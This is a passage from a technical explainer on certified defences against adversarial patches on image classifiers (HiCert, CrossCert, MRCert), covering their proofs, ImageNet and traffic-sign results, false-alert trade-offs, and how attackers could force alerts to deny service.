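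HiCert, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2025, raises an alert on every disagreement and also on any masked copy with low confidence:

w(x) = alert if f(x_M) ≠ f(x) or c(x_M) < τ for at least one mask M.

A clean image x has certified detection under this rule if

f(x_M) = y or c(x_M) < τ for every mask M in the covering mask set.

A masked copy may therefore have the wrong label, provided that the classifier is unsure about it. To prove the guarantee, suppose x meets this condition and an attacker adds a patch that produces a wrong label, so f(x′) ≠ y. Let H be a mask that hides the whole patch. The attacked and clean images are identical under H, so the classifier gives both masked copies the same label and the same confidence. There are two cases:

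1. If the copy under H has the true label y, it disagrees with the wrong label of the whole attacked image, so the detector raises an alert.
2. If the copy under H has a wrong label, its confidence is below τ. The detector raises an alert because of the low confidence, even if the attacker has made all the labels agree.

The attacker can't raise the confidence in the second case, because the patch isn't visible in that copy. HiCert can therefore detect the attack in the earlier example, where every label of a 50 km/h sign was 100 when the patch was under the right-hand mask. If the classifier's confidence in the copy under that mask is only 0.6, HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 still raises an alert.

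### What the threshold changes

The table shows the results of applying the three rules to images that the classifier labels correctly when nothing is masked. Both threshold rules use τ = 0.8. The shares come from Zhou and colleagues' ImageNet results and add up to the classifier's accuracy of 82.5%.

| Masked copies of the clean image | Share of all images | Basic rule | PatchGuard++ | HiCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
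| All correct and confident | 42.4% | Certified, no alert | Certified, no alert | Certified, no alert |
| All correct, some unsure | 26.9% | Certified, no alert | Not certified, no alert | Certified, alert |
| Some wrong, but none confidently wrong | 12.7% | Not certified, alert | Not certified, no alert | Certified, alert |
| Some confidently wrong | 0.5% | Not certified, alert | Not certified, alert | Not certified, alert |

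HiCert's gain over the basic rule comes from the 12.7% of images that have some copies misclassified with low confidence. The basic rule already raises an alert on these images, but an attacker might be able to suppress that alert, and HiCert guarantees that they can't. In return, HiCert raises alerts on another 26.9% of images, all of which the basic rule certifies without an alert.

Certified accuracy for detection therefore rises from 69.3% to 82.0%, while the share of clean images that get a correct label without an alert falls from 69.3% to 42.4%. With a threshold of 1, HiCert would certify every image, so its certified accuracy would equal the classifier's undefended accuracy, but it would also raise an alert on every image.

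The full results show how quickly the cost grows:

| Rule | Certified accuracy for detection | False alert rate | Silent error rate | Accuracy among unalerted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.9 | 13.7% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 82.6% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 98.3% | 82.7% |
| PatchGuard++, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| Basic rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% | 91.3% |
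| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 21.3% | 94.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 6.1% | 97.5% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 1.3% | 98.6% |

Moving from the basic rule to HiCert with a threshold of 0.5 raises certified accuracy by 8.6 points and false alerts by 9.6 points. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 adds another 4.1 points of certified accuracy and 23 points of false alerts. Raising it again to 0.9 adds 0.4 points of certified accuracy and almost 35 points of false alerts. That setting seems to have little use, since the detector then alerts on five out of six images that the classifier gets right.

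PatchGuard++ with a threshold of 0.9 almost never raises a false alert, but it misses nearly all of the classifier's own mistakes and certifies only about one image in seven. Xiang and Mittal had found a milder trade-off with their original network, which was much less accurate. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 28.0% to 39.0%, while clean accuracy, counting alerts as errors, fell only from 62.9% to 60.9%.

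The same threshold affects classifiers differently, because some produce higher confidence than others. With τ = 0.8, HiCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 82.0% with the masked autoencoder but 70.1% with an ordinary vision transformer, although the two have nearly the same undefended accuracy. The ordinary transformer must have misclassified masked copies with high confidence much more often. A developer would need to choose the threshold separately for each classifier.

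In this experiment, HiCert with τ = 0.8 certifies about two-thirds of the images that the classifier mislabels without an attack, while the basic rule certifies none of them. HiCert alerts on all of these certified images before any attack, and an attacker can't suppress that alert while keeping a wrong label.

Guarding against a more flexible attacker raises the false alert rate much more than it lowers certified accuracy. On 5,000 ImageNet images, Zhou and colleagues compared defenses against patches with a total area of 1% of the image, again with τ = 0.8. The false alert rate was 47.1% when the detector guarded against one square, 55.6% against any single rectangle and 61.2% against two squares. Certified accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

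### Tests with real attacks

Zhou and colleagues ran the attacks mentioned earlier on 500 images from each dataset. For each image and each of three patch sizes, they started from 80 random patches and refined each one over 150 steps. They counted a defence as successful on an image only if it raised an alert on every wrong label the attack produced.

In one ImageNet comparison, HiCert with τ = 0.8 succeeded on 94% of the images, the basic rule on 67.2% and PatchGuard++ on at most 49.4%. HiCert's success rate was above 80% for every dataset and patch size.

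The attack had full access to the base classifier but didn't account for the detectors' rules. An attack that did account for them might evade HiCert more often on uncertified images. A detector that alerted on every image would have a 100% success rate, so HiCert's 94% should be read alongside its false alert rate of nearly 50%.

### The case for accepting more alerts

Zhou and colleagues argue that safety usually takes priority over usefulness in safety-critical systems. They compare false alerts to maintenance that interrupts a nuclear power plant and to earthquake detection systems that often raise false alarms. Their main example is a checkpoint where a classifier identifies items and staff inspect any item that triggers an alert. A revolver with a sticker on it must not pass as a tin opener, so labels without an alert have to be reliable.

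At the ImageNet rates, checkpoint staff using the basic rule would skip inspecting 759 of 1,000 clean items, and 66 of those would have the wrong label. With HiCert at a threshold of 0.8, they would skip 435, of which 11 would have the wrong label. The argument is convincing if staff would otherwise inspect everything, because HiCert still saves them more than 40% of the work. It is much weaker for a system that needs a label nearly every time, such as a car reading speed limits.

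Zhou and colleagues noticed that HiCert often treats very similar images differently, and they suggest taking several photographs of an item before deciding. This could reduce false alerts that depend on small differences between the photographs, but not those that occur because the same mask hides a sign's digits every time. If one photograph without an alert were enough to accept the item, an attacker would also have several chances, because the patch would have to get past the detector only once.

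### Most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Suppose that one image in 10,000 is attacked and that the basic rule detects every attack. The rule also alerts on 24.1% of the clean images, which gives about 2,410 false alerts for each real one. Of the clean images that trigger alerts, the classifier labels about 1,320 correctly and 1,090 incorrectly.

In general, let a be the share of images that are attacked, d the share of attacks that trigger an alert and q the share of clean images that trigger one. The share of alerts caused by an attack is then

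a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)·q).

If one image in 10,000 is attacked (a = 0.0001), and a detector alerts on every attacked image (d = 1) and on 24.1% of clean images (q = 0.241), about 0.04% of its alerts come from real attacks. At the same attack rate, HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 (q = 0.566) would produce about 5,660 alerts on clean images for each real attack. Even PatchGuard++ with a threshold of 0.9 (q about 0.002) would produce about 20, and it might well miss the attack.

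The assumed attack rate is only for illustration, but even if one image in 100 were attacked, the basic rule would still raise about 24 alerts on clean images for each alert on an attacked image. If one image in 10,000 were attacked, the detector could alert on only about one clean image in 10,000 for half of all alerts to come from attacks. An attacker can also trigger alerts on purpose, so an alert caused by a patch doesn't always mean that the label is wrong.

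An alert from any of these detectors is therefore weak evidence of an attack. On ImageNet, it is better evidence that the predicted label is wrong, because the classifier mislabels about 45% of the clean images that trigger an alert under the basic rule, compared with 17.5% of all clean images.

Detectors for small changes spread across the whole image involve a similar choice. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a detector that provably rejects every attack within its limit but also rejects some clean images. It compares this with an earlier method whose alerts are guaranteed to be genuine but which misses some attacks. The better detector depends on whether false alerts or missed attacks do more harm.

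### Easier tasks don't always mean fewer alerts

Classifiers label traffic signs far more accurately than ImageNet photographs, but a detector can raise more alerts on the signs. Huang and colleagues report how many clean images PatchCensor accepted on four datasets after fine-tuning on partly hidden images, which gives these alert rates:

| Dataset | Alerts, 0.5% patch | Alerts, 2% patch | Alerts, 25% patch | Accuracy among unalerted images, 2% patch |
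|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0% | 6.9% | 44.1% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | 18.1% | 24.1% | 51.8% | 91.4% |
| Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes) | 22.3% | 29.1% | 57.2% | 95.3% |
| German traffic signs | 16.0% | 28.8% | 71.1% | 98.8% |

The traffic-sign figures come from the table with the lower certified accuracy, 70.3%. If the conflicting figure of 83.7% is right, the detector raised an alert on at most about 16% of the signs for a 2% patch. Without fine-tuning, it raised an alert on 58.7% of the signs.

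Detectors alert less often on CIFAR-10 because the task is easier. On traffic signs, the alert rate depends more on the small symbol in the centre than on the classifier's overall accuracy, because one mask can hide the symbol. Alerts on signs are also less useful. PatchCensor's classifier mislabels only about 3% of signs, so roughly 93% of the alerts are on signs it classifies correctly, compared with 55% on ImageNet.

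The false alert rate also depends heavily on the classifier. Under the basic rule, certified accuracy counts exactly the correctly labelled images that raise no alert, so the false alert rate can be calculated from Zhou and colleagues' published figures. Against a 16-pixel patch on traffic signs, the rate was about 16% with the masked autoencoder, 40% with the vision transformer and 56% with the ResNet. All three had an undefended accuracy between 97.5% and 98.8%, and the masked autoencoder's was the lowest, so accuracy on whole signs is a poor guide to how often a detector will raise false alerts.

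HiCert's trade-off is similar on traffic signs. With the masked autoencoder and a 32-pixel patch, the basic rule has a certified accuracy of 74.3% and a false alert rate of about 24%. HiCert with τ = 0.8 has a certified accuracy of 91.7%, but its false alert rate is about 45%, as only 54.1% of the signs get a correct label without an alert. With τ = 0.9, its certified accuracy is 96.6%, but it raises an alert on about 59% of the signs that the classifier labels correctly.

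## What can an attacker gain by forcing alerts?

An attacker who can't get a wrong label past a certified detector can still use a patch to trigger an alert, which leaves the system without a label it can act on. This is a denial-of-service attack, meaning one that makes a system unusable. Xiang and colleagues argue that an attacker can force Minority Reports to alert every time, and that this matters most where no person can take over, as in a driverless car.

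An attacker who wants the system to stop succeeds whenever the detector raises an alert. McCoyd and colleagues' detector raises one if a patch puts a wrong label among the votes, and otherwise returns the correct label. They write, "Either way, the defender wins," which is true against an attacker who wants a wrong label.

### One changed label is enough

Consider an image that has certified detection and raises no alert when clean. With 36 masks, the basic detector compares 37 labels, one for the whole image and one for each masked copy, and all 37 are correct. For any attacked version x′ of this image,

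w(x′) = alert exactly when at least one of the 37 labels is wrong.

By the proof of certified detection, a patch that makes the label of the whole image wrong always raises an alert. If the whole image keeps its correct label, the patch raises an alert exactly when it makes the label of at least one masked copy wrong, since the two labels then conflict.

The certificate therefore turns an attack on correctness into an attack on availability.

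An attacker can force an alert without changing the label of the whole image. On the certified 50 km/h sign with three masks, a patch might change only the label under the middle mask to 100. The detector would then raise an alert, even though the label of the whole image would still be 50 and a car could safely have used it.

The threshold rules affect how hard it is to force an alert. With HiCert, the attacker only needs to lower the classifier's confidence in one masked copy. PatchGuard++ ignores low-confidence copies, which makes alerts harder to force. But if it has certified the image, a patch that changes the label of the whole image still triggers an alert.

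### An alert takes less skill than a silent error

Causing a wrong label without an alert is much harder under the basic rule:

| | Wrong label without an alert | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Certified image | Impossible within the size limit | Change any one label |
| Knowledge | The base classifier, and which masks already cause errors | A patch that fools the base classifier is enough |
| Position of the patch | Only where every mask that hides it already produces the same wrong label | Anywhere the patch can change a label |
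| Wrong class | The same one in every copy | Any |
| Several photographs of one object | The attack must work in every image the system relies on | One image may be enough, if the system reacts to a single alert |

Xiang and colleagues' tests suggest that an attacker with full access to the classifier can easily cause an alert. The weaker of their two attacks on double masking reduced the undefended vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet to 1.7%, and the stronger one reduced it to zero. If a basic detector used this classifier and had masks for patches of the size used in the attack, the stronger attack would trigger an alert on every image for which detection is certified.

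Forcing a particular wrong label requires more precision. McCoyd and colleagues attacked an undefended classifier of handwritten digits, aiming for one of the labels it ranked least likely. They succeeded on 19% of 100 images with a 4 × 4 patch, 45% with a 6 × 6 patch and 80% with an 8 × 8 patch. On the images where a 6 × 6 patch could succeed, it did so at an average of 41 of the 529 possible positions. Each patch was designed for a single image and position. An attacker who only wants an alert can use any wrong label, so these figures probably understate how often an alert is possible.

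Both experiments changed the pixels directly, so they don't show how reliably a printed patch would trigger an alert from different distances and angles. Most sticker attacks had no effect in the earlier tests on commercial cars, and printing and lighting would also weaken a patch meant to force an alert. However, such a patch might need to work in only one frame.

### When a plain sticker is enough

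On some images, an attacker can force an alert without designing a patch. Suppose the classifier labels an image correctly when any one mask is applied, but mislabels it when masks A and C together hide the important details. The attacker covers mask C's area with a plain block of the mask's colour. The classifier still labels the whole image correctly, but when the detector adds mask A, both areas are hidden, the label changes, and the detector raises an alert.

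A plain block that matches one of the masks can force an alert on exactly those images that pass the check for certified detection but lack two-mask correctness. In Xiang and colleagues' matched comparison on ImageNet, these were about 12% of all images, the difference between the two certified accuracies. The block can't force an alert on the 62% with two-mask correctness because every resulting label is correct, so a designed patch is far more effective.

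The calculation assumes a block 64 pixels wide, which has four times the area of the 32-pixel patch the detector guards against. A plain 32-pixel sticker hides less and would probably work on fewer images. The colour and position could also matter.

Traffic signs are more vulnerable to plain blocks. With a normally trained ResNet-50, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of signs for recovery. A basic detector using that network would therefore raise an alert on more than nine in ten signs, either without an attack or once someone added a suitable plain block. After training on masked signs, the network had two-mask correctness on 60.0% of signs, so blocks that match a mask can't force alerts on those signs.

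### Stopping a vehicle

Most directly, an attacker can stop a system that halts when it is unsure. In 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel immobilised empty driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise simply by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that switched on its flashing lights and stayed where it was. The activists expected it to remain there until someone removed the cone, and they had used this tactic dozens of times over a few months.

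The companies objected to the protest but described little damage. Cruise said the cones had little impact on its fleet but risked causing congestion (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). Waymo called the protest "vandalism" (KSL TV, *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*). Neither company told KQED why a cone disables the cars.

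The protest shows only that people can easily trigger a cautious fallback without any knowledge of the software. It involved no adversarial patch and, as far as anyone has reported, no certified detector.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) studies the same weakness in the software that decides when a car should drive or stop. The attacker can only add harmless-looking objects, such as cardboard boxes beside the road. An automated search found nine previously unknown ways to make three open-source driving planners behave too cautiously, and the paper examines some of them further using simulations and recordings from real vehicles. These attacks don't depend on misclassification, so better image classification wouldn't prevent them.

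### Overloading the people who review alerts

The closest study of deliberately triggered fallbacks, *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021), concerns a different kind of defence. In that defence, a program tries to prove that small changes across an incoming image could not have changed its label. If the proof fails, the system withholds the label and uses a fallback.

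Lorenz and colleagues show how an attacker can make the proof fail by tampering with the training data. They added 1% more images, each with a small white square in the corner and a random label. For a network trained to be provably robust on German traffic signs, the program could still certify 73.5% of predictions on ordinary signs, but only 32.2% when they added the white square to the signs.

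In an experiment on handwritten digits, the attacker controlled the whole training process. The network correctly labelled 98.6% of the digits with the white square, but the program could not certify any of its predictions at the largest allowed change. The system would then have used its fallback every time, even though almost every label was correct.

A masking detector doesn't require the attacker to interfere with training. On a certified image, a patch that fools the ordinary classifier is enough.

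If a is the share of images that trigger the fallback, Lorenz and colleagues give the average cost per image as

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

A person takes seconds or longer to classify an image that a network can classify in milliseconds, so even a modest rise in alerts can create a lot of manual work. For example, an attacker could hide a trigger in many programs submitted to an app store that checks new programs for malware. The automatic check can't certify its results for these programs, and the queue for manual review grows until the reviewers can't keep up.

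The damage depends on how many alerts the reviewers normally handle. At the checkpoint described earlier, staff inspect 241 of every 1,000 clean items under the basic rule. If an attacker could force an alert on every item, the staff's work would roughly quadruple. With HiCert at a threshold of 0.8, they already inspect 565, so their work would less than double. A checkpoint that normally inspects one item in 100 would have 100 times as much work. Reducing false alerts therefore cuts routine work but can leave a system less prepared for forced alerts.

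To reach such numbers, the attacker would need a patch on every item or in a place that every photograph includes. Lorenz and colleagues use a formula and examples to argue that this kind of overload could happen, but they don't measure it on a working system.

Overload has happened in practice, even without an attacker. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that a spike in these requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited for an answer and added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that the company had been unable to handle so many cars needing help at once.

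### Discrediting the detector or reaching a weaker fallback

Forced alerts might also lead operators to ignore the detector or switch it off. This could be the most valuable result for an attacker, because a later patch could then produce a wrong label without anyone acting on an alert. For patch detectors, this is an inference from the alert rates. Staff who see thousands of false alerts for each real attack have little reason to take the next one seriously, and forced alerts would add to the total. But the patch that forces an alert is visible on the object, and an inspector who recognises it as tampering may trust the detector more.

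The attacker may also want the system to use a less accurate fallback. Lorenz and colleagues express the average usefulness of the whole system as

u_total = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback.

For example, if the main classifier is right 90% of the time and a simpler fallback is right 60% of the time, using the fallback for one image in ten gives an overall accuracy of 87%. If the attacker forces an alert on every image, accuracy falls to 60%. Lorenz and colleagues give no measurements for this case either.

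The formula assumes that the fallback performs as well on attacked images as on clean ones. If the patch also fools the fallback, the attacker still gets a wrong label. The detection certificate doesn't prevent this, since it guarantees only the alert, not what the system does next.

### Is a stopped system safer than a deceived one?

Supporters of detection can reply that losing a label is better than acting on a wrong one, and Zhou and colleagues accept more false alerts for the same reason. This argument suits their checkpoint well, since an item can wait for inspection and the worst result is usually a long queue.

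Stopping is less clearly safe for a vehicle in traffic. Taylor reports that San Francisco's fire chief said her department had recorded 66 incidents involving driverless taxis since May 2022, including cars that blocked fire engines. During the power cut, some stopped taxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, points out that clearing them may require moving particular cars first. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of frozen taxis could be a hazard in an earthquake, flood or fire. One stopped car may be safer than one that misreads a sign, but hundreds stopped at once can endanger people outside them.

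Another reply is that an attacker who can reach the sign or the camera could simply cover it. This is a good argument when the attacker wants to stop one particular car. A traffic cone could also stop the car, is cheaper than a patch, and needs no access to the classifier.

This argument is less convincing for a sign that many cars pass. Covering the whole sign also hides it from human drivers, so someone is likely to report it. A small sticker can stay longer. McCoyd and colleagues note that stickers on road signs are common, that people can still understand the signs, and that nobody removes the stickers immediately. A single sticker could therefore affect every car that uses a similar classifier, whereas covering cameras would require access to each car.

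Covering a sign may not trigger an alert either. If the cover is larger than the patch the detector guards against, the masks can't remove it, and the classifier may give every masked copy the same wrong label.

The detector leaves the system worse off if the fallback does more harm than the wrong label would have done. It also lets attackers force an alert with a patch that changes the label of one masked copy but not of the whole image, which would not have affected an undefended classifier's label. *CrossCert*, also by Zhou and colleagues, addresses both problems for some images with unwavering certification, which proves that no allowed patch can change the correct label or raise an alert.

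### Slowing down a recovery defence

Double masking never raises an alert, but an attacker may be able to delay its answer. The basic detector needs the same number of classifier runs for every image, but double masking may need a second round for each dissenting mask. Its cost therefore depends on how the attacker divides the first-round labels:

| First-round labels | Dissenting masks | Maximum classifier runs | Estimated time |
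|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 agree | 0 | 36 | 0.6 seconds |
| 35 share a wrong label and one is correct | 1 | 72 | 1.2 seconds |
| Two labels appear 18 times each | 18 | 684 | 11 seconds |
| All 36 differ | 35 | 1,296 | 22 seconds |

The times assume that each run takes 16.7 milliseconds, as it does for the undefended vision transformer. A car at 50 km/h would cover about 300 metres in 22 seconds. The certificate would still guarantee the correct speed limit, but not that the answer arrives before the car passes the sign.

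An ordinary attack that pushes every copy in which the patch is visible towards the same wrong label only doubles the work. To cause a long delay, the patch must produce many different labels depending on which part of the image the mask hides. This is harder, and Xiang and colleagues measured their timings on clean images, so their results don't show how close a real patch could come to the worst case. Storing results instead of recomputing them would limit the total to 666 runs, or about 11 seconds.

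Challenger masking, the faster variant by Xiang and colleagues, largely removes this weakness but slightly lowers clean accuracy. Its worst case of 71 runs would take about 1.2 seconds.

A developer could instead set a time limit for double masking, but if time runs out before it finishes, the system has no guaranteed label and needs a fallback, just as it would after an alert. With challenger masking, the developer can set aside enough time in advance for all 71 runs, and an attacker can't make the system exceed that limit.

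## Can one defence warn, recover the label and vouch for it?

A certified detector may raise an alert on an attacked image whose label is still right, and a recovery defence does not warn when its label is unreliable. Two newer defences each address part of this problem. CrossCert offers unwavering certification for some images, which guarantees that a patch will neither change the correct label nor trigger an alert. MRCert can certify the label of an incoming image that may already carry a patch.

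Simply running a masking detector alongside double masking doesn't help. The detector alerts whenever the masked copies disagree, and Zhou and colleagues note in *CrossCert* that these are the main cases where double masking has a label to recover. Suppose someone attacks two 50 km/h signs. Double masking returns 50 for the first, which has two-mask correctness, and 100 for the second, on which two masks together hide the digit. The detector alerts on both signs, so the system can't use the alert to decide which label to trust. Suppressing some of the alerts would break the detector's guarantee unless the rule for suppressing them came with its own proof.

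### Two recovery defences that check each other

CrossCert runs two recovery defences on each image and returns the label from the first. In its basic version, it raises an alert whenever the second defence gives a different label. Zhou and colleagues use double masking as the first defence and a vote over small pieces of the image as the second.

Let g₁(x) and g₂(x) be the two labels. A clean image x has unwavering certification if

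both defences have certified recovery for x, and g₁(x) = g₂(x).

No allowed patch can change either label, so the two defences always agree and there is never an alert. The condition for certified detection is weaker:

the first defence has certified recovery for x, or the second has it and g₁(x) = g₂(x).

If the first defence has certified recovery, the returned label can't change. If only the second has it, the vote keeps its label, so any change in the returned label causes a disagreement and therefore an alert.

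For a 50 km/h sign that both defences label correctly without a patch, there are four possibilities:

| Defence with certified recovery | Worst the attacker might do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Nothing | 50, no alert |
| Double masking only | Change the vote to 100 | 50, with an alert |
| The vote only | Change double masking's label to 100 | 100, with an alert |
| Neither | Change both labels to 100 | 100, no alert |

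The two defences have to work differently. If CrossCert ran the same defence twice, the labels would always match and it could never raise an alert.

Both conditions are about whether labels change, so an image can meet them even if both defences give it the same wrong label. The accuracy figures below exclude such images.

### Mistakes the two defences can't share

For a sign in the last row of the table, the basic version assumes that an attacker can push both defences to the same wrong label. The full version of CrossCert checks whether this is possible. For every patch position, it lists the wrong labels that each defence could return, which it can work out from the clean image alone:

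- Double masking could return a wrong label c without an alert only if the base classifier gives c to the clean image under two masks that together hide the patch. The two masks may be the same one.
- The vote could return c only if the attacker can gather enough votes. The untouched pieces that vote for c, plus all the pieces the patch touches, must at least equal the untouched pieces that vote for the correct label.

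If the two lists share no wrong label at any position, the image has certified detection. Consider the earlier sign on which masks A and C together hide the digit, and suppose the lists are as follows:

| Only mask that hides the patch | Wrong labels from double masking | Wrong labels from the vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 |
| B | None | 80 or 100 |
| C | 100 | None |

Neither defence can certify recovery for this sign. But wherever an attacker can make double masking return 100, the vote can't also return 100, so CrossCert raises an alert. If the vote could return 100 for a patch under mask A, the sign would lose its certificate.

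CrossCert also needs a small change to double masking. CrossCert raises an alert whenever a label comes from the last exit, which returns the most common label. But in the original algorithm, an attacker could make even a certified image reach that exit, as in the earlier example where a patch changed only the label under mask B.

CrossCert therefore gives every mask a second round, including those that produced the majority label. On an image with two-mask correctness, the mask that hides the patch always passes, so the algorithm never reaches the last exit. The revised algorithm can be slower, because when an attack leaves one correct label, the original runs a single second round, while the revised one may try many masks before it finds the right one.

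On ImageNet with a 1% patch, the full version raised certified accuracy for detection from 65.19% to 67.84%. The largest gain was for a ResNet on CIFAR-100 with a 0.4% patch, where accuracy rose from 68.47% to 78.74%.

### Which forced alerts CrossCert prevents

Zhou and colleagues report these results with vision transformers. The clean accuracy does not take alerts into account, and unwavering accuracy is the share of images that receive both the correct label and unwavering certification.

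| Dataset | Patch area | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy for detection | Certified accuracy for recovery | Unwavering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 81.73% | 67.84% | 61.86% | 44.68% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 81.79% | 63.15% | 57.83% | 39.52% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 81.55% | 59.51% | 54.63% | 35.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.4% | 92.79% | 84.01% | 78.40% | 52.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 92.48% | 73.18% | 68.57% | 39.07% |
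| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 98.97% | 96.14% | 94.03% | 78.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.70% | 91.57% | 88.71% | 67.73% |

For detection, CrossCert is close to PatchCensor on all three datasets but behind ViP. On ImageNet, it trails ViP by about 6 points with a 1% patch and 11 points with a 2% patch.

Subtracting the columns for ImageNet and a 1% patch shows what an attacker can still do to each group of images:

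| Share of images | Returned label under attack | Alert under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 44.68% | Always correct | Never |
| 17.18% | Always correct | Possible |
| 5.98% | May be wrong | Certain if the label is wrong |
| 13.89% | May be wrong | No guarantee |
| 18.27% | Wrong even without a patch | Not counted |

CrossCert removes the denial-of-service problem only for the first group. An attacker might force an alert on an image in the second group, even though the label is still usable. The system can't ignore that alert, because it looks the same as the alert for a wrong label in the third group.

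The second group is large because the vote certifies far fewer images than double masking does, and unwavering certification requires both. The effect was most extreme for the ResNet on CIFAR-100 with a 0.4% patch, where double masking certified 66.94% of the images for recovery but unwavering accuracy was 14.29%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that poor training settings lowered CrossCert's results there. A more accurate voting defence would enlarge the first group without changing the proof.

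Zhou and colleagues didn't test CrossCert against real attacks, and they don't report how often it alerts on clean images. The guarantee for the first group does limit how often it can do so, because it also covers the clean image. At least 44.68% of the ImageNet images therefore get a correct label without an alert, whether or not they carry a patch.

One suggested use of unwavering certification is at self-service passport counters. A certified passport photograph could match the traveller's live image without an alert, even if an injury or an object partly covered the face. But the certificate covers only images identical to that photograph outside one patch region. A live image also differs in pose, lighting and background, so the counter would need a certificate for the live image itself.

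### Certifying an image of unknown origin

Yatsura and colleagues, working on semantic segmentation, describe how to issue such a run-time certificate. They certify each pixel's label, but the same argument applies to a label for the whole image.

Let z be the incoming image and x the clean original, which the defender never sees. Either z is x itself, or z is x with one allowed patch on some region P. In the second case, restoring the original pixels in P turns z back into x. This is also a change within one allowed region, so x belongs to A(z), the set of images that one further patch could produce from z. Now suppose a recovery defence g satisfies

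g(z′) = g(z) for every z′ in A(z).

Since x is one of these images, g(z) = g(x), so the defence gives the incoming image the same label it would have given the clean original. The defender doesn't need to know the true label, where the patch is or whether there is one.

The certificate doesn't prove the label is correct. If the defence mislabels the clean sign, it may also certify that wrong label.

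The absence of an alert doesn't give this guarantee. On the uncertified sign described earlier, a patch made all four labels 100, and the detector raised no alert. As Yatsura and colleagues explain, the detection proof needs the detector's decision on both the attacked and the clean image, and the clean image isn't available. If all the labels of z agree, we can conclude only that either the label is unchanged or the clean image would have raised an alert. The basic detector's false alert rates make the second case too common to ignore.

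A researcher can't try every attack to find out how many attacked images would get a run-time certificate. Yatsura and colleagues instead check whether each clean image has a recovery certificate against two patches. The attack adds one patch, and the run-time certificate has to cover one more, so a two-patch certificate for the clean image guarantees that every attacked version of it will get a run-time certificate. A clean image with this two-patch certificate has round-trip certification.

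A vote is harder to certify against two patches than against one. In the earlier example with 224 strips, a second patch raises the number of votes the correct label needs from 160 to 207. Yatsura and colleagues divide each image among several masked copies. When they use columns, they need at least five copies for one patch and nine for two, so each copy shows less of the scene when there are two patches. In what they call a toy example, where each of the two patches covers only 0.1% of the image, they could certify 42% of the pixels on one dataset and 28% on another.

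### Why double masking can't vouch for an attacked image

Double masking keeps more clean accuracy than a vote, but its usual check fails on exactly the images that most need a run-time certificate. The check requires the true label y, which nobody knows for an incoming image z. The natural replacement is the base classifier's label for the whole image:

f(z_MN) = f(z) for all masks M and N in the covering mask set.

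Zhou and colleagues prove in *MRCert* that no successfully attacked version of a certified image can pass the check. Suppose the clean image x passes the check and a patch turns it into an image z with a different label, so f(z) ≠ f(x). Let H be a mask that hides the patch.

1. The copies of z and x under H are identical, so f(z_H) = f(x_H).
2. Since x passed the check, f(x_H) = f(x).
3. The copy of z under H therefore has the label f(x), which differs from f(z), so z fails the check.

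Comparing the masked copies only with one another would rarely help. An attacked image could then pass only if the patch changed the label of the whole image but not that of any masked copy.

The same result holds for any image that double masking labels correctly without a patch, even if the image has no recovery certificate. If an attacked version z were mislabelled and passed the check, the recovery proof applied to z would guarantee the wrong label f(z) for every image in A(z), including the clean original, which double masking labels correctly.

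Adding more masks to every step doesn't solve this either. Zhou and colleagues show that a version of double masking built for two patches can recover more labels, but its check still compares the labels of all the masked copies with the label of the attacked image, and the copy that hides the patch still gets a different label.

### How MRCert uses up to four masks

MRCert first tests whether the image looks clean, then whether it looks as if it carries one patch or two, and chooses the certificate's condition accordingly. It stops at the first row whose test succeeds:

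| Test | Label returned | Condition for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| All copies under two masks have the label of the whole image | Label of the whole image | The same holds under any three masks |
| Some mask gives a label that stays the same when any two masks are added | Label under that mask | Some mask gives a label that stays the same when any three are added |
| Some pair of masks gives a label that stays the same when any two are added | Label under that pair | No certificate |
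| None of the above | Label of the whole image | No certificate |

Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a 50 km/h sign as 100. The first test fails because the classifier labels the sign as 50 when a mask, H, hides the sticker. If that label stays 50 under any two further masks, H passes the second test and MRCert returns 50. If it also stays 50 under any three further masks, MRCert issues a certificate.

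To see why four masks are enough, let z be the attacked sign and z′ any image that one more patch could produce from it. Let N be a mask that hides this further patch. A copy of z′ under both H and N is identical to the same copy of z, so its label is 50, and it stays 50 under any two additional masks. This settles each possible outcome for z′:

1. If z′ passes the first test, all its copies under two masks share one label. The copy under H and N has the label 50, so the shared label is 50.
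2. If some mask D passes the second test, its label stays the same when H and N are added. That copy has the label 50, so D's label is 50.
3. If neither test succeeds, H and N together pass the third. Any other pair that passes must also have the label 50, because adding H and N to it gives a copy labelled 50.

MRCert therefore returns 50 for every z′. The clean sign is one of these images, so its label is also 50.

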